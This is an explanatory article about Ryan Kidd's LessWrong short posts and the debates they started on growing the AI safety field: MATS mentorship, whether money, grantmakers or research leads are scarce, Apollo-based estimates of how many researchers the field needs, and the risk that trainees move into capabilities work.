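# Ryan Kidd's LessWrong shortform posts on building the AI safety field

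## Who Ryan Kidd is and what the short posts contain

Ryan Kidd is an Australian who trained as a physicist and runs MATS, a research programme that prepares people for work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Since 2023 he has posted short notes on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members write mostly about AI and human reasoning. The notes are about how the AI safety field should grow. This work, called field-building, includes training researchers, funding them and founding organisations for them to work in, but not doing the research itself. Most of the notes are slight. One is a chart with a sentence above it, another is a rough calculation, and several are plain lists. Much of the interest is in the arguments that other people started in the comments.

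LessWrong gives each user a shortform page (the newer name is "quick takes") for thoughts that don't merit a full article. The EA Forum, a sister site for effective altruism, has the same kind of page. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Anyone can reply on a shortform page, but only its owner can start a thread, according to the notice at the top of the page of Emrik, an EA Forum user.

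LessWrong readers can cast a karma vote on a comment to show whether they want more of that sort of thing on the site, and a separate agreement vote to show whether they think it is right. By the spring of 2025, Kidd's note on how fast the field should grow had 5 karma and −12 agreement, according to *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. Readers mildly welcomed the note but disagreed with its answer. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established users, so a handful of people can produce scores of that size.

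### What MATS does

MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. It started out as SERI MATS and was for some years the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.)

The programme resembles an apprenticeship. MATS admits cohorts of scholars, lately called fellows, and matches them with mentors. The mentors are established researchers at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits, or at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The call for applicants to MATS 8.0 described a two-month research phase in which each scholar spends at least an hour a week with a mentor and exchanges messages in between. Research managers on the MATS staff hold separate one-to-one check-ins to coach scholars and clear obstacles, and there are seminars or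 workshops two or three times a week. By 2026 the main programme had grown to twelve weeks. Some fellows continue their research afterwards in an extension phase.

MATS said in the advertisement for its summer 2026 cohort that it had supported 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. It also said that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. One of these start-ups is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told applicants that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS published these figures to recruit applicants, and it gave no comparison group for the 80%. Fellows already wanted such work and were good enough to beat other applicants, so a fair number would presumably have entered the field anyway.

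Kidd allows for this in his case for the programme. Replying on the EA Forum to an evaluation by the research consultancy Arb, he wrote that MATS prioritises acceleration over conversion, mostly speeding up people who are already heading into the field. He argued that researchers take a long time to develop, many drop out along the way, and much of the necessary knowledge passes only from mentor to apprentice, while mentors are few and hard to reach. A MATS scholar should therefore be compared with a junior researcher who applies for a grant, moves to a city with a research community and hopes that a mentor answers an email. That comparison is sensible, but it means the benefit of MATS lies in months saved and quality gained, which are much harder to measure than the number of people in jobs.

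### His roles, and his stake in the argument

Kidd did a physics PhD at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2023 and organised the university's effective altruism group for three of those years. He became co-executive director of MATS in 2022 and its chief executive in 2026. In 2023 he co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre where several safety organisations and programmes share space, and he still sits on its board. In *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot Stories podcast interview, he talks about moving from a Brisbane physics department to Berkeley.

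Kidd entered AI safety as an outsider. He recalls that in his first month, someone told him a newcomer has to work out "what tier of god-tier you are". He took this to mean that a physics PhD and three years of running a successful student group did not qualify him to do the research. He has since written that nobody needs a PhD to contribute, and that he hopes the field can become "a much broader church". The programme he runs is nonetheless highly selective, and that tension comes up more than once in the threads.

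Since 2023 he has also been a regrantor at Manifund, a charitable funding platform that gives chosen individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. His grants there range from $250 to $39,000 and have funded, among many other things, a safety textbook, a pilot incubator for research organisations, travel to conferences and a musical about AI safety. When Hobbhahn proposed a contest for plans that would work if transformative AI came soon, Kidd commented that he was tempted to set it up with Manifund money as a weekend project.

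All this gives him a stake in most of what he writes about. A shortage of trained people in the field would be a reason to expand MATS, and a shortage of organisations would be a reason to expand start-up incubators. Kidd has advised one such incubator, Catalyze Impact, since 2023 and joined its board in 2026. MATS also raises money on Manifund, where he hands out funding, and the transactions on his profile there include donations to MATS of $150,000 and $80,000.

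Kidd is open about at least part of this. He has said that he would like to see a "GiveWell for AI safety", named after the charity evaluator, and that he would fund one himself if not for the obvious conflict of interest. Elsewhere on Manifund, he asked for more public analysis of what safety organisations achieve and said he knew of very little.

A stake is a reason to check someone's claims, though it isn't evidence that they are false. But it can affect which conclusions a person considers. In a 2024 exchange about whether the field needs help founding new projects, a LessWrong user called Elizabeth suggested a conclusion that Kidd, as head of MATS, was unlikely to reach first. She wrote that if the job market cannot absorb the people MATS trains, perhaps MATS should shrink. She was partly worried that those without jobs might end up in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more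 powerful rather than safer.

A MATS survey originally put the share of alumni working or interning on capabilities at 7%, and Kidd later posted a correction revising it to 1%. He explained that the old figure wrongly included two people who had finished the programme too late for the report to cover them. Two others belonged to the right cohorts but had answered the survey after the data closed. Including them would make the figure 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but he thought it misleading to add them and leave out other late responders. His reasons are fair and he gave them in public, but the difference between 1% and 4% is two people, and the programme decided whether to count them. Kidd's notes are worth reading in good part because he has access to application data and alumni surveys that almost nobody else has, but this also means that outsiders can seldom recalculate his figures.

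### The posts in order of date

The notes of 2023 are mostly attempts to map the field. Those of 2024 and 2025 are more often about bottlenecks, pay and growth.

- March 2023: reasons that AI companies might have for accepting safety standards.
- March 2023: takeaways from an AI safety conference.
- April 2023: a list of research that might be useful for AI safety.
- May 2023: the types of organisation that do alignment research, sorted by funding model.
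- May 2023: the goals of MATS.
- 12 July 2024: "Why does the AI Safety Community need help founding projects?", on the shortage of organisations and of people to build them.
- September 2024: a pointer to his reasons for granting $25,000 to PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that competes with MATS for some of the same people.
- Late 2024: a chart of hourly stipends at AI safety fellowships, with a few outside jobs for comparison.
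- Early 2025: a list of questions for field-builders.
- Early 2025: a calculation of how fast the field should grow, which takes the Apollo programme as its yardstick.
- 1 June 2025: pay at AI safety and effective altruism nonprofits, which Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, drew from US tax filings.
- 7 September 2025: the yearly growth in applications to MATS, and whether the field is growing at the same rate. Two days later he added a figure for BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses.

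Kidd (2023) gave some of the thinking behind MATS's goals in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a memo from the same month as the note on those goals. He argued that more alignment research should happen in parallel. He reasoned that if advanced AI is near, the existing teams may not have enough time to do the work sequentially. Different research agendas should also fail for different reasons, so that one mistake does not ruin them all. The field had no settled paradigm and needed more plans, above all for the worst case. New funders were also looking for technically able leaders who shared the field's aims, and might back worse people if they found none. Kidd had made all these arguments for more researchers and teams before he posted any of the notes on growth.

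Of the short posts, the July 2024 note on founding projects has stayed in use the longest. The LessWrong reading list *AI safety and entrepreneurship* includes it, and the *Founder Toolkit* summarises it as an argument that AI safety has a bottleneck in organisation-building. Kidd gave part of the reasoning in the exchange with Elizabeth, where he said that independent research is usually a bad bet and that most newcomers should join teams working on a fairly small number of promising directions. Those teams need founders, and he developed the case in a longer essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, where he complained that grantmakers had held back young organisations, sometimes on purpose. One practical result is a directory of incubators, funders and guides on AISafety.com. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) announced the directory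 and credited it largely to Kidd, who had noticed that he kept sending would-be founders the same links.

The PIBBSS grant differs from his others in funding work that Kidd's own expectations do not favour. He described most of what PIBBSS supports as "blue sky" or basic research, some of which has a low chance of success but might prove critical if alignment turns out to be harder, or AI progress more abrupt, than he expects. In the full version, *Why I funded PIBBSS*, posted on 15 September 2024, he admitted that his money would make little difference to a programme with such a large budget. He gave anyway because the big funders had been moving away from this kind of work. He limited the grant to the minimum the project had asked for, so that other donors would have time to look at it, and declared no conflict of interest.

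### The questions for field-builders

Early in 2025 Kidd posted a set of what he called crucial questions for anyone who runs a field-building programme. In slightly different words, they are:

- What is the most important problem in your field, and if you are working on something else, why?
- Where is everyone else dropping the ball, and for what reason?
- Does your work fill a gap in the talent pipeline?
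- Which resources are abundant and which are scarce, and how could you turn what is abundant into what is scarce?
- What would show you that you are succeeding, or that you are failing?
- What is the programme like for the people who go through it?
- Whom would you copy if you could copy anyone, and how would you do it?
- Is the programme better than what would have happened without it?
- Who are your clients, and what do they want?

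The first question is one the mathematician Richard Hamming was known for asking his colleagues at Bell Labs. The rest would suit a business. Kidd posted no answers with the list, but his other writing contains several, and they give a fair idea of how he works.

The central question is which resources are scarce. MATS has plenty of applicants, but the field has few experienced researchers, so the programme works to turn applicants into researchers. Mentors' time limits how many it can produce. Kidd suggests that without the programme, a junior researcher would be waiting for a reply to an email.

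He keeps running lists of neglected projects. As a regrantor, he has asked for proposals for an advice service for prospective PhD students, community spaces outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and ways to develop "Connectors" outside universities. Connectors is his term for people who open new research directions. He has also updated an older list of projects he wanted to see with what became of them. Some now existed, and Palisade Research had come close to the recruiting pipeline for security specialists that he had in mind. He dropped the idea of a New York hub after a comment from Sam Bowman, the professor whose research group it would have served.

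Kidd has a weaker answer to the question about success and failure, and he knows it. He notes that AI safety work aims to lower the risk of a catastrophe, that nobody can directly observe a reduction in that risk in the near term, and that the things people can observe may be badly misleading. In a discussion of whether MATS should admit applicants at random and compare those who got in with those who didn't, he made the strongest case he could for such a trial. He also asked what anyone would gain from the results, which would take 6 to 18 months.

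The list of nine questions doesn't cover whether a programme might do harm, for instance by training people who go on to speed up AI development. Elizabeth had pressed Kidd on that the year before, and a field-builder could answer all nine well without addressing her objection.

People who argue with Kidd mostly dispute his answers rather than his questions, and three disputes recur. The first is whether the field is short of money, researchers, or people able to lead and found organisations. The second is how fast the field should grow, and whether anyone can calculate that. The third is whom programmes like MATS should select and how much to pay them, and this is where critics have been bluntest about the quality of MATS's own scholars.

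## Whether money or people hold the field back

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety work, extended the deadline for a batch of grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) appealed for candidates. In the comments, an applicant later posted a rejection email that put the number of applications at over 1,500, and concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary.

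Applicants had been making this complaint for some time. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), whose title refers to a careers charity, an EA Forum user asked why hiring more people would be wrong when there is money and the cause is urgent. Fellowships also have far more applicants than places, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026).

A field can have too many applicants and still be short of people if the applicants lack the skills it needs. In 2023, John Wentworth and Marius Hobbhahn said AI safety was short of money and jobs, Ajeya Cotra said it was short of people to evaluate grants, and Kidd said it was short of people who can lead others.

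### Money and jobs

For years, grantmakers had told Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that they had more money than good projects to spend it on. In July 2023 he reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed within a month or two. One funding round had attracted far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for his research, could no longer afford every grant it wanted to make. He said that most of his information was word of mouth and that he didn't know whether the change would last.

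A commenter blamed FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in late 2022. FTX had given money away freely, so more projects started and more people joined the field. When it failed, the remaining funders had less money to give to a bigger field. Wentworth concluded that grants for recruiting and training junior people make a lot less sense when money is short, which is awkward for MATS.

Some parts of the field were shorter of money than others. Another commenter compared the two funders' AI safety grants for 2022. Open Philanthropy had made 53, worth over $70 million in total, with a median of $239,000. The Long-Term Future Fund had made 135, worth about $5 million, with a median of $19,000. A shortage at the smaller fund would hurt independent researchers badly but barely affect a well-known institute. A commenter from FAR, a safety research organisation, said that it could certainly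 use more money, but would still rather hire someone good enough than have that person earn a high salary elsewhere and donate. This answer is more useful than most in the debate because it compares the value of a hire directly with the value of donations.

Two months later, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that there were 2 to 20 capable people for every position. The lower figure includes only people who could contribute within a month of being hired. The higher figure adds those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method. He based the estimate on Apollo's applicants, people whom Anthropic, DeepMind and the training programmes had turned away, and MATS scholars who had trouble finding work after the programme. He also called the piece "certainly biased" because he had just founded Apollo.

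His remedy was to fund more organisations, starting with groups of up to five people at $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of them failed, since most of those people would otherwise not be working on AI safety. He partly accepted the objection that mentors were the real limit, but replied that every senior person was once junior and that many fairly junior people would make good mentors if someone let them try. A new group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work.

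At the upper end of Hobbhahn's range, twenty people per place could do the work if somebody mentored them, and Kidd thinks mentorship is what is missing. The two men could therefore agree about every applicant.

One person who replied to Hobbhahn had led a team as a data scientist, spent a year and a half on alignment research alone, and been rejected by many organisations. The commenter later edited the comment to say that the post had led to a good position. So at least one rejected applicant needed an introduction more than a new organisation.

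### People to evaluate grants

Cotra, who handled technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied under Hobbhahn's post that the organisation wanted to spend more on AI safety and could think of many projects it would be excited to fund, but had too few people to assess them. She had no team and was the only person there whose main job was funding technical research, though she expected one colleague to join in October. She had chosen not to put out an open call for applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. New organisations also had to clear a higher bar than individuals. Seed grants to young founders often led to complications, and no senior person had had time to work out a policy on such grants.

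To an applicant, this looks the same as a shortage of money, because they don't get a grant either way. But another $10 million would have done little for Open Philanthropy compared with a second grantmaker like Cotra. Some people doubted her explanation. A commenter on Wentworth's post had already pointed out that Open Philanthropy publicly raised its bar for grants after FTX collapsed, as funders do when money is tight.

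By 2026, funding was much less in doubt. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year, and a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. He wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

One unconvinced reader divided an estimated 1,400 full-time AI safety workers by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker, which didn't seem like a heavy load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the number of people already employed was the wrong measure of the workload. Much of the job now, the grantmaker argued, is to think of an organisation that ought to exist, find a founder and help it start.

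Another reader, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations, including MATS, that could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can still have a funding gap because it wants donors other than Coefficient Giving, because its extra plans fall below the funding bar, or because nobody has had time to look at it again. Only the last of these is a shortage of grantmakers.

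Muehlhauser also said that Coefficient Giving often hires people straight out of university for these jobs, but can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. So evaluators are scarce partly because there are too few people to supervise them, which is Kidd's diagnosis applied to a funder.

### People who can lead

Kidd had set out that diagnosis in May 2023, two months before Wentworth's post, in his memo on parallelising alignment research. Besides its case for more research in parallel, the memo rests on two further cruxes, meaning claims on which the rest of an argument turns:

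- What mainly limits parallel research is the supply of good research leads, people able to set a direction and supervise others in it.
- The best way to produce research leads is good mentoring, together with a cohort of peers.

MATS provides mentoring and a cohort of peers, so much of the case for Kidd's programme depends on the claim about leads.

He supported this with four observations. Redwood Research had shrunk, partly because it couldn't hire or train more research managers. Few alignment organisations had started despite enormous interest. Anthropic was hiring heavily, but its safety teams were still small. MIRI, an older alignment institute, had long had a hiring freeze but took on five people immediately when one particular researcher joined.

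The MIRI case is the strongest evidence because the visible change was the arrival of a person. But it is only one case, and MIRI may have resumed hiring for other reasons. Redwood's contraction can also support a different explanation, since Hobbhahn listed it among the disappointments that may have made funders cautious.

Kidd's first reason why leads are harder to produce than engineers was that tutors for machine learning engineering are plentiful. Other people can therefore copy bootcamps that teach it, such as MLAB and ARENA, and run them at scale. Engineers also don't need to share the field's aims as closely as leads do, so there are more candidates.

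A lead needs a threat model (an account of how AI might cause a catastrophe) and an idea of how the research would help prevent it. Alignment research seldom produces clear evidence that a line of work was worth doing. Much of the work that is ready to start could also make AI more powerful, so someone has to weigh that risk, and a new kind of AI system can disrupt the whole research agenda. Leads therefore need judgement, which they mostly pick up from mentors. Kidd's advice was to "download, but don't defer", which means learning how your mentor thinks and then looking for the mistakes.

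He also called contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one. Roughly, another engineer helps an existing project finish sooner, while another lead lets a new project begin.

Kidd has since expanded his list of scarce people, writing in a later EA Forum comment that the supply of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits growth. By adding grantmakers, he concedes Cotra's point. The longer list is probably more accurate but harder to refute, because almost any project that doesn't happen lacks a leader, a founder or a funder.

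### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice consulted employers on this question. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024, it surveyed 31 leaders and hiring managers, mostly about technical work. The report sorted researchers into Connectors, who open new directions, Iterators, who advance existing ones by experiment, and Amplifiers, who manage and scale teams. Organisations with fewer than ten staff and safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted Iterators, while organisations of ten to thirty people wanted Amplifiers most. Few employers wanted a Connector, because the founder was typically one already and everyone else worked on the founder's agenda.

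About eighteen months later, the host of the podcast Into AI Safety asked Kidd where the easy gains in field-building were, and he named Amplifiers.

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They complained most about a lack of senior people to supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality drops, so organisations hire those who need almost no supervision, even when they have money for more. Because they can't risk a bad hire, they trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate over credentials, interviews or publications. This favours people who have already been through a fellowship such as MATS. A few larger organisations did have the capacity to take more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them.

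AI coding tools were making things worse for juniors. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and correct bad design in generated code, while junior engineers tend to accept it and build something that somebody later has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so demand may fall sooner. Most of the technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments.

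The two studies agree with Kidd, but they are not independent of him, because MATS ran both. For the later one, MATS chose the organisations, Teichman did all the interviews and wrote the report, and Kidd gave guidance and edited. The report synthesises impressions, gives no counts for most of its findings, and draws on fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said that nobody had formally checked, though he thought the three types were still pretty solid.

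There is little outside evidence to compare with these studies, because much of the published work on hiring in AI safety comes from Kidd, MATS or staff at Coefficient Giving. The best supported claim is that senior researchers are scarce. The claim that founders are scarce is based on anecdote and on reasoning from other shortages, and incubators don't seem to publish figures on how many promising founders they see.

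Employers may also be turning away some of the senior people they say they lack. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had talked with several people about moving into the field and heard that experienced candidates came across as "too rigid and rule-bound". Another commenter blamed hiring by staff with no training in recruitment. Teichman interviewed employers and funders, who are poorly placed to identify good candidates they failed to recognise.

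### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

Invented numbers can illustrate Kidd's explanation. Suppose a field has 40 supervisors who can each look after three juniors, and all 120 junior places are full. Each year 5% of the juniors, or six people, become supervisors. After the first year, the field has 46 supervisors and 138 junior places but only 114 juniors, which leaves 24 openings. If 240 capable people apply, employers reject 216 of them, or 90%, and still complain that they can't find the people they need.

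The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Openings | Capable applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 216 of 240 |
| Twice the money | 24 | 216 of 240 |
| Twice the applicants | 24 | 456 of 480 |
| Ten more supervisors from outside | 54 | 186 of 240 |
| 10% of juniors become supervisors, instead of 5% | 48 | 192 of 240 |
| Four juniors per supervisor, instead of three | 70 | 170 of 240 |

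More money doesn't add places in this example, and more applicants only mean more rejections. The number of places grows each year by the share of juniors promoted to lead times the number of juniors each lead can supervise, here 5% times three, or 15%. A programme that turns juniors into leads raises the share promoted, which is Kidd's argument for MATS.

But the biggest gain comes from asking each supervisor to take one more person. The limit of three is a judgement about how much quality would suffer, and Hobbhahn thinks the field is too cautious in such judgements. He also thinks many juniors could already lead if someone paid them to try. If so, money can pay for more supervisors, and the second row of the table is wrong. Good enough pay could also attract experienced people from other industries.

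### The exchange about rejection

The same question came up more heatedly in an EA Forum exchange, where people objected that AI safety organisations call urgently for recruits and then reject nearly everyone. Kidd doubted that it was useful to compare these organisations to Harvard and Google, which also reject most applicants. He wrote that Harvard and Google want enrolments and profits, and are probably less picky than AI safety organisations because they are very large and don't need such unusual skills. Their status and Google's pay also attract applicants they didn't have to recruit.

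He accepted part of the complaint. People rejected by Harvard or Google can go to another good university or technology company, but AI safety offers few such alternatives because, by his estimate, it employs only 2,000 to 4,000 people full-time. The best option for many rejected applicants is a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. He admitted that this can be deeply unsatisfying for people who think, as he does, that human-level AI is near.

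Kidd didn't defend the field's hiring practices as a whole. Many operations jobs, such as those in finance or human resources, don't require specialist knowledge or much devotion to the mission, yet MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for them. He attributed this to the number of applicants. That seems right. If an operations job can have a 2% acceptance rate and still have plenty of suitable candidates, a similar rate for research jobs doesn't show that suitable candidates are rare.

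Kidd liked the idea of publishing application statistics but was wary of the resources needed to give each rejected applicant tailored advice. Statistics would at least let people judge their chances before spending a week on an application. A more useful number than the acceptance rate is how many rejected applicants the organisation would have hired if it had had someone to manage them.

### What a large grant would reveal

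One way to find out what is scarce is to add a lot of money and see where it gets held up. If Wentworth's 2023 diagnosis still holds, organisations that receive a large grant should hire within months, largely from people they had recently turned down, and the new staff should do decent work. If evaluators are scarce, the money should sit unspent at the funder. Well-known groups would get their grants renewed while new groups waited, and hiring more evaluators would shorten the wait.

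If Kidd is right, organisations should receive the money but leave much of it unspent. They would advertise senior posts and fail to fill them, or fill them by poaching from one another, which would not make the field bigger. Junior hiring would increase only where a new lead had arrived, as it did at MIRI.

The FTX years were a crude trial of this kind. Funding rose sharply, and according to the commenter who described those years, projects multiplied and people joined. So money did lead to growth, at least in headcount. It is less clear how much of the work was good, and the same commenter thought some of it should never have been funded.

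Muehlhauser's $1 billion is a larger but less clean test, because Coefficient Giving is adding money and looking for founders at the same time. If the search for founders works, evaluators can produce some of the leaders Kidd says are missing, as Muehlhauser says they already do. A sceptical commenter wanted evidence of how often this succeeds before accepting that the field needs more grantmakers, and pointed out that almost everyone thinks they need more capacity.

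## How fast the field should grow

Early in 2025, Kidd tried to calculate how many researchers AI safety needs. He assumed that aligning very advanced AI would take as much work as the Apollo Program, which landed people on the Moon. By his count, 90,000 engineers and scientists worked on Apollo for nine years.

He expected AI to do much of this work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research seemed to think that AI systems which were both near and plausibly safe could speed up AI research and development 30-fold, so Kidd assumed the same for every safety researcher. For the time available, he used a forecast by Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance. Davidson expected less than three years to pass between AI that can do about 20% of the economy's mental work and AI that can do all of it. Kidd rounded this to three years. An FTE-year is one person's full-time work for a year, so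 the calculation runs:

- 90,000 people × 9 years = 810,000 FTE-years of work
- 810,000 ÷ 30 = 27,000 FTE-years with help from AI
- 27,000 ÷ 3 years = 9,000 researchers

Kidd also compared the field to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people and built the first atomic bombs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was unsure how to interpret Kidd's numbers. He thought that only about 2,500 scientists and engineers had worked at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, and that most of the people elsewhere were purifying nuclear material.

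The table shows how many researchers the field would need for different projects and speed-ups. The figures are based on Kidd's three-year window and on three years of work for the Manhattan Project.

| Speed-up from AI | Apollo's engineers and scientists | Whole Manhattan Project | Los Alamos only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 9,000 | 4,300 | 80 |
| 10-fold | 27,000 | 13,000 | 250 |
| 3-fold | 90,000 | 43,000 | 830 |
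| None | 270,000 | 130,000 | 2,500 |

The field already has more than enough people if we compare it to Los Alamos and assume a tenfold speed-up, but it would need 90,000, many times its current size, if we compare it to Apollo and assume a threefold speed-up. We can't determine from the Moon landing which estimate is closer to the truth.

The 30-fold speed-up looks less far-fetched in late 2026 than it did when Kidd wrote. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. But Kidd's calculation depends on how much sooner a safety team gets a result, not on how much of the work AI does. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster, and the Apollo-based estimate would be 27,000 people.

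Shlegeris liked the spirit of the exercise but called it "a bit too wacky to be that informative". He thought Greenblatt's and Davidson's predictions were inconsistent, probably because AI that could speed up research 30-fold would also bring more powerful AI sooner, shortening the three years. He also found it odd to treat the arrival of AI that can do everything as the deadline for solving alignment. The deadline could come earlier if a less capable system can already do catastrophic harm, or later if people can control the more capable AI well enough to have it continue the research.

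### Research that has to happen in sequence

Garrett Baker, another LessWrong user, objected that the calculation assumes people can divide up all research. He cited the software engineers' saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Without a term for research that must happen in sequence, he wrote, a calculation like Kidd's will always lead to the conclusion that the field has too few people and should grow more.

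Suppose a problem needs 100 researcher-years of work, and 10 of them have to be done in sequence because each result depends on the last. Ten researchers would finish in 19 years, with 10 for the sequence and 9 for the rest. Ninety researchers would need 11 years, and 900 would need just over 10. The last 810 researchers save less than a year, and adding more can't bring the total below 10 years.

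How much this matters to Kidd's answer depends on where the 30-fold speed-up comes from. If AI makes each step 30 times faster, the ten-year sequence takes four months and fits easily into his three years. If the speed-up comes from running many AI systems in parallel, the sequence still takes ten years. Some steps may also be hard to speed up, such as training a large model or observing how it behaves in use.

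Baker thought that if serial research is the limit, the field might still need many people, but should give up a fair amount of growth to attract those who are best at such research, perhaps mathematicians and physicists.

In his 2023 memo, Kidd had already cited the lack of serial time as a reason to have more teams with different agendas. He also argued that alignment organisations should stay small, because an organisation that outgrows its research managers loses focus. More teams raise the chance that one of them is pursuing the right agenda, but they don't help that team finish sooner. Baker's objection is therefore stronger against the calculation than against the memo.

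### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and the like. It found that the technical side was growing by 21% a year. The author used an AI research tool to find organisations, estimated each one's size from its website, and used some data that Kidd had shared.

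The count is probably low. It leaves out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and it includes only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. Readers also named organisations it had missed, although one who worked at a listed institute said perhaps only a quarter of the institute's staff should be counted. Kidd later put the field at 2,000 to 4,000 people.

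Kidd's target of 9,000 counts only technical researchers, so the fairest comparison is with the 600 technical researchers in the field now. At 21% growth a year, they would take 14 years to reach 9,000. Kidd used a rate of 28% in *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, slides for a talk to ALIGN Japan, and at that rate it would take 11 years. If the field already has 4,000 people who could all do the work, it would reach 9,000 in less than four years at 25% growth. Even someone who accepts the Apollo comparison would therefore need a better count of the field to say whether it is badly behind.

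In September 2025 Kidd posted that applications to MATS had been growing by 70% a year and asked whether this was the growth rate of AI safety. Two days later he added that, according to Josh Landes, applications to BlueDot Impact had been growing 4.7-fold a year. The field can't be growing at both rates. If both held for three years, MATS would get five times as many applications and BlueDot about a hundred times as many.

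Applications measure interest, and one person can apply to several programmes and reapply the next year. Good advertising also brings in more applicants without creating jobs. Kidd gave a better answer to his own question two months later in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and those from would-be mentors 2.2-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so most of the additional applications were rejected.

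### Whether growth does harm

All this assumes that a bigger field is a better one. In 2023 critics said that programmes like MATS were trying to build a mass movement, and MATS replied in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. It listed three criticisms:

- The programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or training places.
- They add to the hype about AI, and some of the people they encourage end up in capabilities research.
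- They bring in too many people who are naive or who defer too much to others, which makes the field's thinking worse.

MATS called these concerns real and important. On jobs, it pointed out that some alumni had started projects that were attracting funding and hiring people. On capabilities, it argued that one more person should make a bigger difference in safety because far fewer people work on it. MATS counted each added scholar as offsetting 5 to 10 capabilities researchers.

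One defence of MATS illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities. But powerful AI would probably also arrive a little sooner. If some safety research has to happen in sequence, as Baker argued, extra safety researchers can't make up for the lost time.

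In 2024 Elizabeth suggested that MATS should perhaps shrink, combining the first two criticisms, too few jobs and a drift into capabilities research. The alumni figures give some support to the claim that jobs are scarce. In the survey whose capabilities figure Kidd corrected from 7% to 1%, 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Some of the 29% will have preferred to work independently, but Kidd thinks independent research is usually a poor choice.

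There is much less evidence that alumni without jobs drift into capabilities research. In the comments on his founders essay, Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced AI, and that very few worked at OpenAI in any role. About 80% worked on AI safety. If MATS's ratio is used to weigh safety researchers against capabilities researchers, these figures look very good. Suppose that, out of every 100 alumni, only 8 of the 80 in safety would have stayed out of the field without the programme. At the lower end of the ratio, those 8 would outweigh 40 capabilities researchers, and MATS has produced only two per 100 alumni. The ratio is a guess, though, and it assumes that the added safety work is useful.

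Some critics don't accept that assumption. About 22% of all MATS alumni work on safety at for-profit companies, and whether that counts as a success depends on what you think of the companies. Kidd allowed that someone could reasonably call this work "safetywashing", meaning work that makes a company look safer than it is, though on balance he disagreed. The survey categories can't resolve this disagreement, because alumni on AI companies' safety teams generally described their own work as alignment or control, and some also ticked capabilities. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites the programme's 80% but notes how little anyone knows about what happens to people after other technical fellowships, which makes it hard to compare MATS with them.

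Kidd gave the 2% figure in reply to a commenter who had helped MIRI recruit people between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest influence was on a workshop participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but by the end had decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so. The commenter thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm, but said that recruiters influence whole careers while knowing little about the people involved. Kidd conceded that some companies his alumni now join may look much worse in a few years, as happened with OpenAI. He had no remedy beyond encouraging people to choose their careers carefully, and thought the field had to accept some of this risk to solve alignment in time.

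Kidd said he didn't really understand the third criticism, dilution. If outreach attracts weaker people, he argued, funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and grantmakers can slow growth as a last resort. Most smart people don't work on AI safety, so a larger field needn't be worse. Even if the average researcher were weaker, he expected the total effect to be better.

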